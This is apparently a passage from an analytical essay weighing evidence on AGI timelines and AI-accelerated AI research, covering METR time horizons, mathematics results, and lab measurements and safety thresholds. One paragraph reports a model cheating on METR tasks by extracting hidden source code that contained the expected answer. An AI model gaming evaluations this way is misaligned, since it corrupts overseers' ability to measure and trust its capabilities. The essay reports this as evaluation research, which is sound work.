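In 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote that there was "virtually no chance" that scaling alone would lead to AGI. They argued that scaling laws apply only to predicting text, that developers were already using most of the good text available, and that companies were under market pressure to build smaller models. They thought scaling might continue for another couple of factors of ten, or might already be finished. They expected that models could teach themselves, as AlphaZero did, in only a few areas, possibly including programming.

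Nobody can test the main claim now, because the companies did not rely on scaling alone. Anyone who took the claim to mean that AI was about to stop improving was wrong. But Narayanan and Kapoor were largely right about where self-teaching would work, since progress has been fastest in programming and mathematics. These areas matter more than the word "exception" suggested.

In a 2024 video responding to Aschenbrenner, the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder argued that he underestimated the limits on energy and data. Aschenbrenner expected the largest computing clusters to need about 10 gigawatts by 2028 and 100 gigawatts by 2030, while a large power station produces about one. Those dates are still ahead, so we can't yet tell whether she is right about energy. The shortage of data has not stopped progress so far, because models can also learn from problems whose answers a computer can check,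 but her objection still applies in fields where computers can't check the answers.

Other critics focused on how much data the models need. A child may hear about 100 million words by the early teens, while Llama 3 trained on roughly 100,000 times as much text. These critics inferred that language models would do badly at tasks unlike those in their training data, and in 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor could point to poor scores on tests of how efficiently a system learns new skills. The best-known of these tests are the ARC-AGI series by the AI researcher François Chollet. The third version puts the model in small, unfamiliar games without telling it the rules. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company's new model scored 99.9%.

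So the prediction failed on the kind of test the critics favoured. But the score measures how well a trained model can work out a new game, not how much data its training required. The need for so much training data could still be a serious obstacle in fields where each example takes months to collect.

Continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience after training, is another candidate. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in 2025 that a language model resembles a series of saxophone students who each play once and leave written notes for the next, and that nobody could learn the instrument this way, however good the notes were. He predicted that companies would struggle to use models as employees because the models would not improve with months of practice on the job, even if they did well on tests. Developers have since given models longer memories and better ways to take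 notes, but Genewein and colleagues still list continual learning among the additions that human-level AGI needs.

### Byrnes's undiscovered core

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, makes the most radical proposal. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has discovered and that language models lack. As evidence, he cites the human cortex, the outer layer of the brain, which he regards as a more or less uniform learning algorithm. He adds that its design has to be simple enough to fit in the human genome, an argument close to Yudkowsky's about human evolution. He thinks developers extend language models to each new field with ever more computing power and engineering, while an AI with the core could work out a new field for itself, as a person does.

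Byrnes predicts that language models will never be able to found a company and grow it to $1 billion in annual revenue without human help, however much developers add to them. He acknowledges that he does not argue for this belief in the essay. No model is known to have done this, but it would take many years of failure to support the claim that none ever will. The genome is good evidence that a compact design can produce general intelligence, but it does not show that a large one can't.

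One objection is that if such a powerful algorithm existed, somebody would have found it by now. Byrnes replied that nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, despite a million-dollar prize, and that the proof might still turn out to be simple. In November 2026 people working with AI proved it. His reply still holds, because an undiscovered proof did exist. But the result is evidence against his separate claim that language models would help find the new algorithm only as ordinary research tools do.

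Byrnes's argument is also a problem for anyone who finds the bicycle analogy reassuring. He rejects the premise that pre-trained models will reach AGI, yet he expects a more abrupt takeoff than most people who accept it. He guesses that the new kind of AI will arrive in 5 to 25 years, could train on something like a single consumer graphics card, and might need no more than 30 person-years of research to get from the first impressive version to superintelligence. By his account, *AI 2027* assumes millions of person-years for the same progress. If he is right, the present trend is a bad guide to when superintelligence will arrive, because a component is missing, but the takeoff could be faster.

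### The record in mathematics

FrontierMath is a set of original and very difficult mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check. When the research group Epoch AI introduced it in November 2024, the best models solved less than 2% of the problems. By September 2026, the best score was 94%. Todd (2026) uses this figure in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* to show how far progress exceeded his own forecast. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier.

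Someone already knew the answers to those problems, so open problems are a better test of whether models can go beyond what people have written. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points. An internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in May 2026, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*.

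On 8 September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow and one of seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to find a computer-checked proof that the equations can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI adopted the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen.

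A month later OpenAI released 372 mathematics papers that its models had produced. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson discusses them in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). One paper gives a faster way to compute the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. The standard method takes a number of steps proportional to n log n for a signal of length n, and the new one reduces the power of the logarithm from 1 to 0.9999999999999. Aaronson does not expect anyone to use it soon, and he knows of no direct practical use for any of the results. But he expects the ideas behind them to become useful once people understand them, as has often happened in mathematics.

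In *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?*, the astrophysicist Adam Frank (2026) calls the results an undoubted achievement but points out that people gave the machines both the problems and the history of earlier work on them. Most human mathematicians also work on problems and with methods that others left them. But Frank is right that these results do not show whether a model can decide which problems are worth working on.

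In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), Aaronson complains about critics who replace each milestone with a new one as soon as AI reaches it. He recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have agreed that the time to panic would be when AI solved one of the prize problems. The complaint is fair when applied to people who promised to reconsider and then did not, but that doesn't mean the milestone was a good one. Deep Blue played chess like a master without the general intelligence that many people had assumed a machine would need.

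The mathematical results show that models trained on human text can discover things no person knew, at least in mathematics. This rules out one version of the missing-component argument, that such models can only recombine what people already know. However, mathematics suits models unusually well because a proof checker can give them feedback on whether they have succeeded.

### The length of tasks models can complete

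METR's measurements cover more ordinary work over a longer period. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and computer security, and records how long they take. It then runs each model six times on each task and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time. The model's "time horizon" is the task length, in human time, at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model works, since models usually finish several times faster than people.

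| Model | Year | Human time for tasks the model completes half the time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 9 seconds |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about a working week |

Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its horizon of about two hours therefore does not mean that it has an even chance at every two-hour task.

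*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated the measurements with longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) puts the latest doubling time at roughly 3.6 months, which matches the faster pace since 2024 and means task length grows about tenfold each year.

Some people expected the trend to speed up. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had thought there were fairly good arguments that a large increase in reinforcement learning would bring an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. Greenblatt (2025) reports in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that progress that year was only somewhat faster than before, with no very large jumps. Models passed eight hours about six months later.

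*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, predicted a slowdown instead, in 2026 or 2027. It argued that companies had expanded reinforcement learning quickly because it started from a small base. A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises total training compute by only 9% if it starts at 1% of the total, but multiplies the total by 5.5 if it starts at half. This reasoning is sound, but the slowdown had not appeared by November 2026, perhaps because total spending also kept growing.

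The individual figures are much less certain than the trend. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The interval is wide because the older tests contained few tasks too hard for the model, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on those tests. The newer tests include longer tasks, but most of their human completion times are estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results with more realistic errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. The doubling time itself could also be wrong if METR's stronger professionals attempted the harder tasks, a possible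 bias that remains untested.

It is also unclear whether each doubling represents the same amount of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the statistician William Fithian compared how long 228 tasks take people with how hard they were for 26 AI systems. He found that a 30-minute task is hardly more difficult for AI than a 2-minute one, but that difficulty rises steadily beyond 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GPT-4 was at the bottom of the easy range in 2023, so some of the apparent acceleration just after that may come from using human time to measure progress. This can't explain the growth from hours to a week.

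Cheating also makes task length harder to measure. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated in the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The measured task length depended heavily on how METR treated cheating attempts.

### Work that is hard to check

Unlike most jobs, METR's older tasks have clear instructions and an automatic score, and a newcomer can do them without knowing the project. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours, so even a very long time horizon does not settle Patel's question about continual learning. METR also found that AI performance is substantially lower when people judge the work as a whole than when automatic tests score it.

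In the November update, METR added tasks that call for judgment. It asked models to design evaluations for its researchers to use, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the researchers found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor said he was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks, which fits what he and Narayanan wrote in 2024. But models have improved on these tasks too. A year earlier METR rated all of them "clearly below the bar" at designing evaluations, and it now rates Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". There are too few such tasks to tell how fast models are improving.

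In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work. None met the standard it expects of an employee, even though two of them had the highest scores on Epoch's own capabilities index. Overall scores on the index can also hide differences between fields. Lee's earlier comparison, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, put GPT-6 Astra two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 overall but three points behind it in software engineering.

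The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that task-length charts are badly misleading. He uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to estimate how long a task can be before models fail more than a fifth of the time. Faisal reports Naam's results as about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart are 33 and 41 times higher.

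Such a large ratio does not have to mean that the models are 33 or 41 times less capable than the chart implies. Suppose a model succeeds at 50% of 14-hour tasks and 80% of one-hour tasks. Making the tasks 14 times shorter has raised its odds of success fourfold, from 1:1 to 4:1. On a curve like METR's, making them 14 times shorter again, to about four minutes, raises the odds fourfold again, to 16:1, or 94%. Now suppose that 15% of real assignments fail for reasons unrelated to their length, such as unclear instructions or a missing file. To succeed at 80% of all assignments, the model has to succeed at 94% of the rest. The task length it can handle at the 80% standard therefore falls from an hour to about four minutes, although the model has not changed.

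Naam addresses the objections that some of the employees' tasks may be impossible and that he had to infer the METR figures from a different index. He is right that nobody should read METR's chart as a measure of everyday work. An employer also has to deal with unclear instructions, whatever the cause of the failure. But his comparison mixes the difficulty of long tasks with the messiness of real ones, and AI may improve at handling each at different rates.

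### Easy questions and reliability

Reliability is the last of the proposed missing components and the easiest to test. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) contains 544 questions that most people can answer, in groups of four variants. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the front mugs have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

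The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The same five averaged 86% when they had to answer correctly on repeated attempts and on every variant of a question. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text.

Kelly and colleagues kept only starting questions that at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 had got wrong, so their results overstate how often models fail at easy questions in general. Unlike FrontierMath, the results still show that it is unsafe to infer from a model's best results that the model can do everything a person finds easier, even though a person who could solve research-level mathematics problems would almost never miscount mugs.

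These results are surprising given METR's. If a week-long task consisted of 2,400 one-minute steps and any mistake ruined it, a model would have to get each step right 99.97% of the time to finish half of such tasks. Models that miss 2% to 4% of simple questions must therefore be finishing long tasks despite making mistakes. In programming, they can run the code, see that it fails and correct it, so most mistakes don't ruin the task. They get no such feedback when they answer a question about a picture.

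Unreliability could therefore matter less than it seems in work that provides feedback, and more in work that doesn't. Reliability also looks more like a level that models have to reach than a component they lack. The 12 models that Kelly and colleagues chose as representative answered between 18.6% and 92.4% of question groups consistently. Present methods can make models more reliable, but nobody knows whether those methods can make them reliable enough to work without supervision.

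### Pre-training alone, and with everything added to it

Much of the argument over whether "scaling works" confuses the claim that pre-training alone can reach AGI with the claim that pre-training can reach it when combined with reinforcement learning, tools and software that lets a model act as an agent.

The evidence is against the first claim. In February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5, which it presented as a step forward in pre-training. On a competition for American school students, GPT-4.5 scored 36.7%, compared with 9.3% for its predecessor GPT-4o. But o3-mini, a cheaper model that OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length, scored 87.3%. More pre-training had helped a great deal, but reinforcement learning had helped far more. The leading companies have since combined the two. Todd finds that four sources of progress have all kept working: pre-training, reinforcement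 learning, more computing while the model is answering, and better software around the model.

Reinforcement learning still depends on pre-training. It strengthens whatever leads to a correct answer, so the model first has to succeed occasionally. If the model solves a type of problem once in 1,000 attempts, 10,000 attempts give it about ten successes to learn from. If it succeeds once in a billion, the same number of attempts will almost certainly give it none. Better pre-training can therefore make a problem learnable even if the pre-trained model still fails at it nearly every time.

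The AGI premise covers the whole combination, so it could still hold even if Narayanan and Kapoor are entirely right about scaling alone. However, the premise becomes empty if "present lines" includes anything developers may ever invent. A model that keeps learning on the job would be a natural extension of today's systems. But if Byrnes's algorithm succeeded by learning from scratch on a single graphics card, using nothing from language models, the AGI premise would fail, even if the companies that build today's systems also built the algorithm.

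These additions weaken the bicycle objection, which compares AI developers to a maker who keeps refining wheels and frames and never thinks of adding a wing. In 2020 a language model could not work through a long calculation, search the web or test its own code, and developers added each of these abilities within a few years. A critic who identifies something today's models lack must therefore also explain why developers will not be able to add it.

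Developers' past success at adding parts does not show that they have added every part AGI might need, and the parts added so far are not a representative sample. Reasoning at length, using tools and learning from trial and error all help most when a model can find out whether it was right, and developers naturally began with problems where that is easy. Feedback is slower and less certain when a model has to choose a research direction or learn an employer's unwritten preferences. The evidence of progress on this kind of work is a handful of tasks on which the best models have only recently come close to the standard.

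## Measurements of AI speeding up AI research

Both the superintelligence premise and the speed premise are easier to defend if AI does a growing share of the work that produces better AI. During 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each published figures on how far this has gone. The figures seem to conflict, largely because they answer four different questions:

- What share of the code does AI write?
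- What share of research tasks can AI complete?
- How much more does each researcher get done with AI than without it?
- How much faster do the company's models improve?

The speed premise is about how fast models improve, and that rate can stay the same while the other three numbers rise.

Suppose a project takes researchers 100 hours. AI makes 80 hours of the work ten times faster and leaves the other 20 hours unchanged. The project now takes 8 + 20 = 28 hours, which is about 3.6 times faster. Even if the 80 hours of work took no time, the project would still take 20 hours, which is only five times faster.

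The company's models might still not improve any faster. Suppose each project ends with an experiment, and the company's chips were already running experiments day and night before AI sped up the researchers' work. The researchers now finish their part sooner and wait in a longer queue, but the chips complete the same number of experiments each month. AI could write nearly all the code in such a company without speeding up its progress. In practice, the researchers would probably use some of the time they saved to plan better experiments, so progress would speed up a little.

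### How much the code is worth

Claude wrote 80% of Anthropic's code by mid-2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The share was above 90% in September, according to the company's filing to go public. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had guessed that AI could write 90% of the code and still make engineers less than twice as productive, because people can use it to produce a lot of code that has very little value.

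Anthropic also reported that its engineers were producing eight times as much code as in earlier years. METR researcher Kwa (2026) argues that coding agents must therefore have more than doubled each researcher's productivity. The argument assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

Commenters on the forum version of Kwa's post pointed out that if every piece of code needs a fixed amount of other work, such as deciding what to build and checking the result, there is a limit to how much output can grow from faster coding alone. If coding took half of an engineer's time, making it instantaneous could at most double the number of finished pieces. To finish eight times as many, engineers would previously have had to spend at least seven-eighths of their time coding. More likely, much of the new code has less thought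 behind it or would not have been worth writing before. One commenter's company can now test more product ideas but finds good ones about as often as it used to.

According to Anthropic's filing, daily code per engineer in the third quarter of 2026 was more than 45 times its 2024 level. This does not mean that Anthropic's models are improving 45 times as fast.

### Trials with real developers

The best way to measure how much AI speeds up each researcher is to assign its use at random. METR did this in early 2025 with 16 experienced programmers, who worked on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. The programmers took 19% longer on those tasks. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

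The models in that trial are now far out of date. A follow-up by METR (2026) found that programmers from the original trial took about 18% less time with newer AI tools, and newly recruited ones about 4% less, though both results were compatible with no effect. The follow-up probably understated the benefit, because 30% to 50% of the programmers held back some tasks that they did not want to do without AI, and AI likely helps most with those tasks.

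METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoided this problem by giving everyone AI. Participants had eight hours to speed up a program for fine-tuning, or training an existing model further for a particular use. METR randomly gave each person either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released about four months later. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they worked 1.8 times as fast.

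This is the most direct evidence that newer models help people do AI research faster. But it comes from a pilot with a single task, which a computer can score by timing the program. The speed-up might be much smaller for someone deciding which experiment to run. The pilot also compared one model with another, so it doesn't show how much faster either group was than people without AI.

### What researchers report about themselves

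Companies have mostly relied on asking their staff to estimate the speedup. METR (2026) cites two such estimates, a gain of about four times from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview and about two times from METR's own research, and notes that both reports recommend great caution. The 2025 trial supports this caution, because its participants were wrong even about whether AI had helped. METR (2026) also concluded that a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and how it framed the questions.

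Even an accurate measure of how much more productive each researcher becomes would not show how much faster the models improve. Anthropic estimated that to double overall progress, AI would have to raise productivity about ten times more than it had observed, or roughly 40-fold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and guesses that making researchers about five times faster would be enough.

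Suppose overall progress rises as a fixed power of the gain per researcher. A fourfold gain then makes progress 1.8 times as fast if a fivefold gain is enough to double it, but only 1.3 times as fast if doubling takes a 40-fold gain. The same answer from the same staff could therefore mean a major acceleration or a modest one, depending mainly on how much a shortage of computing power holds researchers back.

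### The share of research that Claude leads

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presented an index of the share of the company's AI research and development that AI does. Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic measured AI's role in its own research and development. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, including messages between staff, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how people carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated AI's role on a scale from none to full autonomy. AI "leads" a task if it does most of the work from general instructions while a person supervises. AI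 was at least a collaborator on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it with full autonomy.

Claude was therefore rating Claude, and both copies could make the same mistakes. Anthropic could check this by having people rate a random sample of the same tasks. But a consistent bias would affect the level more than the trend, and bias alone probably doesn't explain a rise from less than 1% to 26% in six months.

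Claude's share of tasks can also rise because the total number of tasks grows. If people still do 100 tasks and Claude takes on 35 small ones that nobody would otherwise have done, Claude leads 26% of the tasks without replacing any human work. How much this affects Anthropic's figure depends on how much weight the index gives to small tasks.

Anthropic distinguishes engineering, such as writing code and overseeing training, from research, which includes deciding what to try. To test research judgement, the company compared Claude's choice of next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real projects. According to The Next Web, Claude matched the human's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. That is rapid improvement on a skill that many critics expected to remain human, although choosing one step well is easier than choosing a research programme.

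### The tasks that OpenAI's agents finish

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates how often agents complete the tasks researchers give them. In October, agents completed without help 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but failed 75% of the time at writing the complex code that serves models to users. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) also reports this failure rate.

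A simple model shows how much time an agent might save at these rates. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, and instructing the agent and checking its work takes half an hour. If the agent fails, the person still has to do the whole task.

| Tasks | Agent succeeds | Average human time per task | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, March | 23% | 2.8 hours | 1.1 times |
| All, October | 46% | 2.1 hours | 1.4 times |
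| Code that serves models | 25% | 2.75 hours | 1.1 times |
| Monitoring training runs | 79% | 1.1 hours | 2.7 times |

On these assumptions, agents saved little time in March and a useful amount in October. The real gain could be larger, because a failed attempt may still produce something useful, or smaller, if people miss some of the failures.

The percentages cover only delegated tasks (The Rundown AI, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks*, 2026). The success rate could rise just because researchers learn what agents are good at and stop giving them unsuitable work. It could also understate progress if researchers give better agents harder work.

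An earlier OpenAI update, *Research acceleration* (2026), reports that by mid-August agents were doing 3.1 workdays of effort for every workday of human labour, whereas before June they had done less total work than people. But over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed a person to intervene at least once, and very little of the agents' output was high-level planning. OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide which tasks had succeeded, so these results also depend partly on an AI's judgement of AI work.

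Use of the agents has grown even faster than their success rate. The median OpenAI researcher used a little over $600 worth of AI a day in mid-August and $2,400 a day in the November figures. This measures how much OpenAI puts into research, and the company warns that overall progress probably won't grow as fast as such numbers.

### Anthropic's overall progress

The most important evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees, and examined internal data on test scores, computing and staff numbers. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds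 that METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

METR's main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. Unreleased models strongly affect the result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise no change in the rate.

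A faster rise in scores is not enough to show that AI caused it. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its index started rising 90% faster in April 2024, around when developers began training models to reason at length. AI was doing little AI research on its own then, so most of the speedup must have come from people finding a better method. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration at Anthropic, and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. But METR also thinks that other factors helped in late 2025, and calls the 80% figure substantially uncertain.

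Outsiders cannot check the estimate properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said this information could help other AI developers. METR also disclosed that a member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. The assessment is still better evidence than a company's account of itself, because METR took no payment, saw the private data, and openly criticised the redactions.

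The difference between a speed-up of 1.9 and one of 2 matters for Anthropic because its safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that crossing it requires progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version was less certain, and that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of its main indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the company had already crossed its early-warning threshold by July, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's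 models at that time was low. Cotra thinks Anthropic has crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

The result also bears on the dispute about how much gains in researchers' productivity speed up progress. If doubling progress took a 40-fold gain in productivity, Anthropic's researchers would have had to become many times more productive within a few months of reporting a fourfold gain. More likely, Anthropic's estimate was too pessimistic, progress has not quite doubled, or things other than AI contributed more than METR thinks.

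### Why Google DeepMind found no speed-up

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, though AI wrote most of its production code. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* reports that the company's internal capability index had risen steadily, and that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google DeepMind attributed its Gemini 4 Argon model's unusually high score to more computing power and organisational investment.

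This is consistent with OpenAI's 46% and Anthropic's 26%, which are shares of tasks and of work, because AI can write most of the code while overall progress stays on trend. It conflicts with METR's estimate for Anthropic, because both concern the rate at which models improve. The companies may differ, since the best coding model could help its own developer most. Their indexes may also contain different tests, and a company that looks at only a few noisy scores can miss a difference of 1.4 or 1.9 times.

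AI could have sped up research even if the rate of progress stayed steady. Suppose harder problems would have slowed progress by 20%, and AI made the remaining progress 25% faster. The two effects would cancel (0.8 × 1.25 = 1), so the graph would show no change, and AI would have been useful without causing an intelligence explosion.

In an interview published in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains. He used the term to mean AI helping to build its successors, which is much weaker than Anthropic's requirement that a system do so with full autonomy. His remark is compatible with the October report, despite seeming to disagree with it, because a factor can also be "major" without making progress faster than before. He gave no figure for the size of the effect, and the company's measurements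 deserve more weight than a phrase in an interview.

Computing power complicates all these comparisons. OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August than at any time since its records began in January 2025, but OpenAI also had far more chips, so it cannot attribute the whole increase to agents.

An episode at OpenAI in August suggests that chips are scarce. The company moved work on its Astra models into more secure environments, and over the following week the number of chips used for certain kinds of training on those models fell by 59%. Researchers quickly used about 85% of the freed chips for other models. A company that already has useful work for every chip will gain less from extra automated researchers than one with chips to spare. OpenAI expects computing to become a more important constraint as other bottlenecks ease.

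METR found no obvious bottleneck at Anthropic that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). A bottleneck is the main reason to expect an early acceleration to fade. But Anthropic redacted the details of bottlenecks, so the public has only METR's conclusion.

### "Sixty years without empirical validation"

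At the end of November, *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) argued that the intelligence explosion Good described had gone sixty years without empirical validation, and that there had been "exactly zero instances" of it. According to the paper, people had designed every major advance, attempts at self-improvement had levelled off after one or two rounds, and progress had followed smooth curves with no sign of acceleration.

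The central claim is still true in its strict sense. No AI system has kept improving itself without people, and Anthropic's own index shows no work that Claude does with full autonomy. METR reports that AI cannot yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

Sixty years without an intelligence explosion is still weak evidence against one. Good's argument is about what would happen once a machine could design machines better than people can. For nearly all of those years, no machine could do a useful part of AI research, so both believers and sceptics would have expected no explosion.

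El Louadi's evidence that progress was smooth has a more basic problem. El Louadi calculated the main graph's line for "observed" loss by applying a scaling law to the growth in training compute. Such a line will be smooth whatever happened, so it cannot show whether AI has begun to speed up its own development. Epoch's index, which uses test results, had already accelerated in 2024.

The paper also notes that yearly gains on MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while spending rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion. But scores cannot exceed 100%, and a smaller gain in points can represent at least as much improvement when scores are already high. For example, going from 50% to 66.1% removes about a third of a model's errors, and going from 90% to 93.6% removes slightly more than a third.

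El Louadi is right that much of companies' progress has come from rapidly growing resources. This objection is weaker now than it was in 2025, because METR has since found an acceleration at Anthropic that faster growth in training compute does not explain. If METR is right, AI is already speeding up AI research, which is the first part of what Good's argument requires. There is still no evidence that each round of improvement makes the next one come sooner.

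### What would show that the loop is accelerating

Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The evidence so far doesn't show whether it will compound, because a company whose rate of progress doubled once and then stayed constant would have the same record so far as a company at the start of an intelligence explosion.

To tell them apart, a company could measure how long its software takes to double in efficiency, while holding its numbers of chips and human researchers constant or correcting for their growth. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the first two together would take only about a month and a half longer with returns to research effort of 0.8 than with returns of 1.25. Such estimates could easily be wrong by that much, so the company would need to measure at least three or four doublings to see a clear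 pattern.

Test scores could serve the same purpose if the tests remained hard enough for the best models and covered work that a computer cannot easily check. The scores would also have to include unreleased models, because a company can speed up or delay its releases without changing its research. Frequent releases can also look like faster progress, so Epoch AI spreads each improvement evenly over the days between record scores. It then compares eight kinds of growth curve instead of assuming that progress has accelerated.

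Repeated trials like METR's pilot would help show whether AI is the cause. Each new model would have to increase research productivity enough to help produce a similarly large improvement in the next. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this requires a gain of about 15% for each point on the Epoch index. Over four points, that rate would multiply productivity by about 1.75, so METR's result of 1.8 would roughly meet the condition if it held for all AI research and the two models were four points apart. To find out, researchers would have to repeat the trial on many kinds of work, including choosing experiments, and give both groups the same computing power.

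Anthropic already has some of the necessary data, including estimates of algorithmic progress that METR saw but could not publish. The company plans to let several outside organisations place evaluators inside it with about the same access as its own risk assessors. These evaluators could track the same measurements from one model to the next, but the public will learn whether the loop of AI speeding up AI research is accelerating only if Anthropic lets them publish the results.

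## Surveys and the record of forecasts

Surveys of AI experts usually ask when AI will match people. A few also ask how soon superintelligence would follow, which bears directly on the argument's later premises. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) report one such survey, which they conducted in 2012 and 2013. They asked respondents to assume that machines could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and then to estimate the chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 2 years and within 30 years of that point.

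| Group | Replies | Median chance within 2 years | Median chance within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 10% | 60% |
| Conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 15% | 90% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 5% | 55% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 5% | 50% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 10% | 75% |

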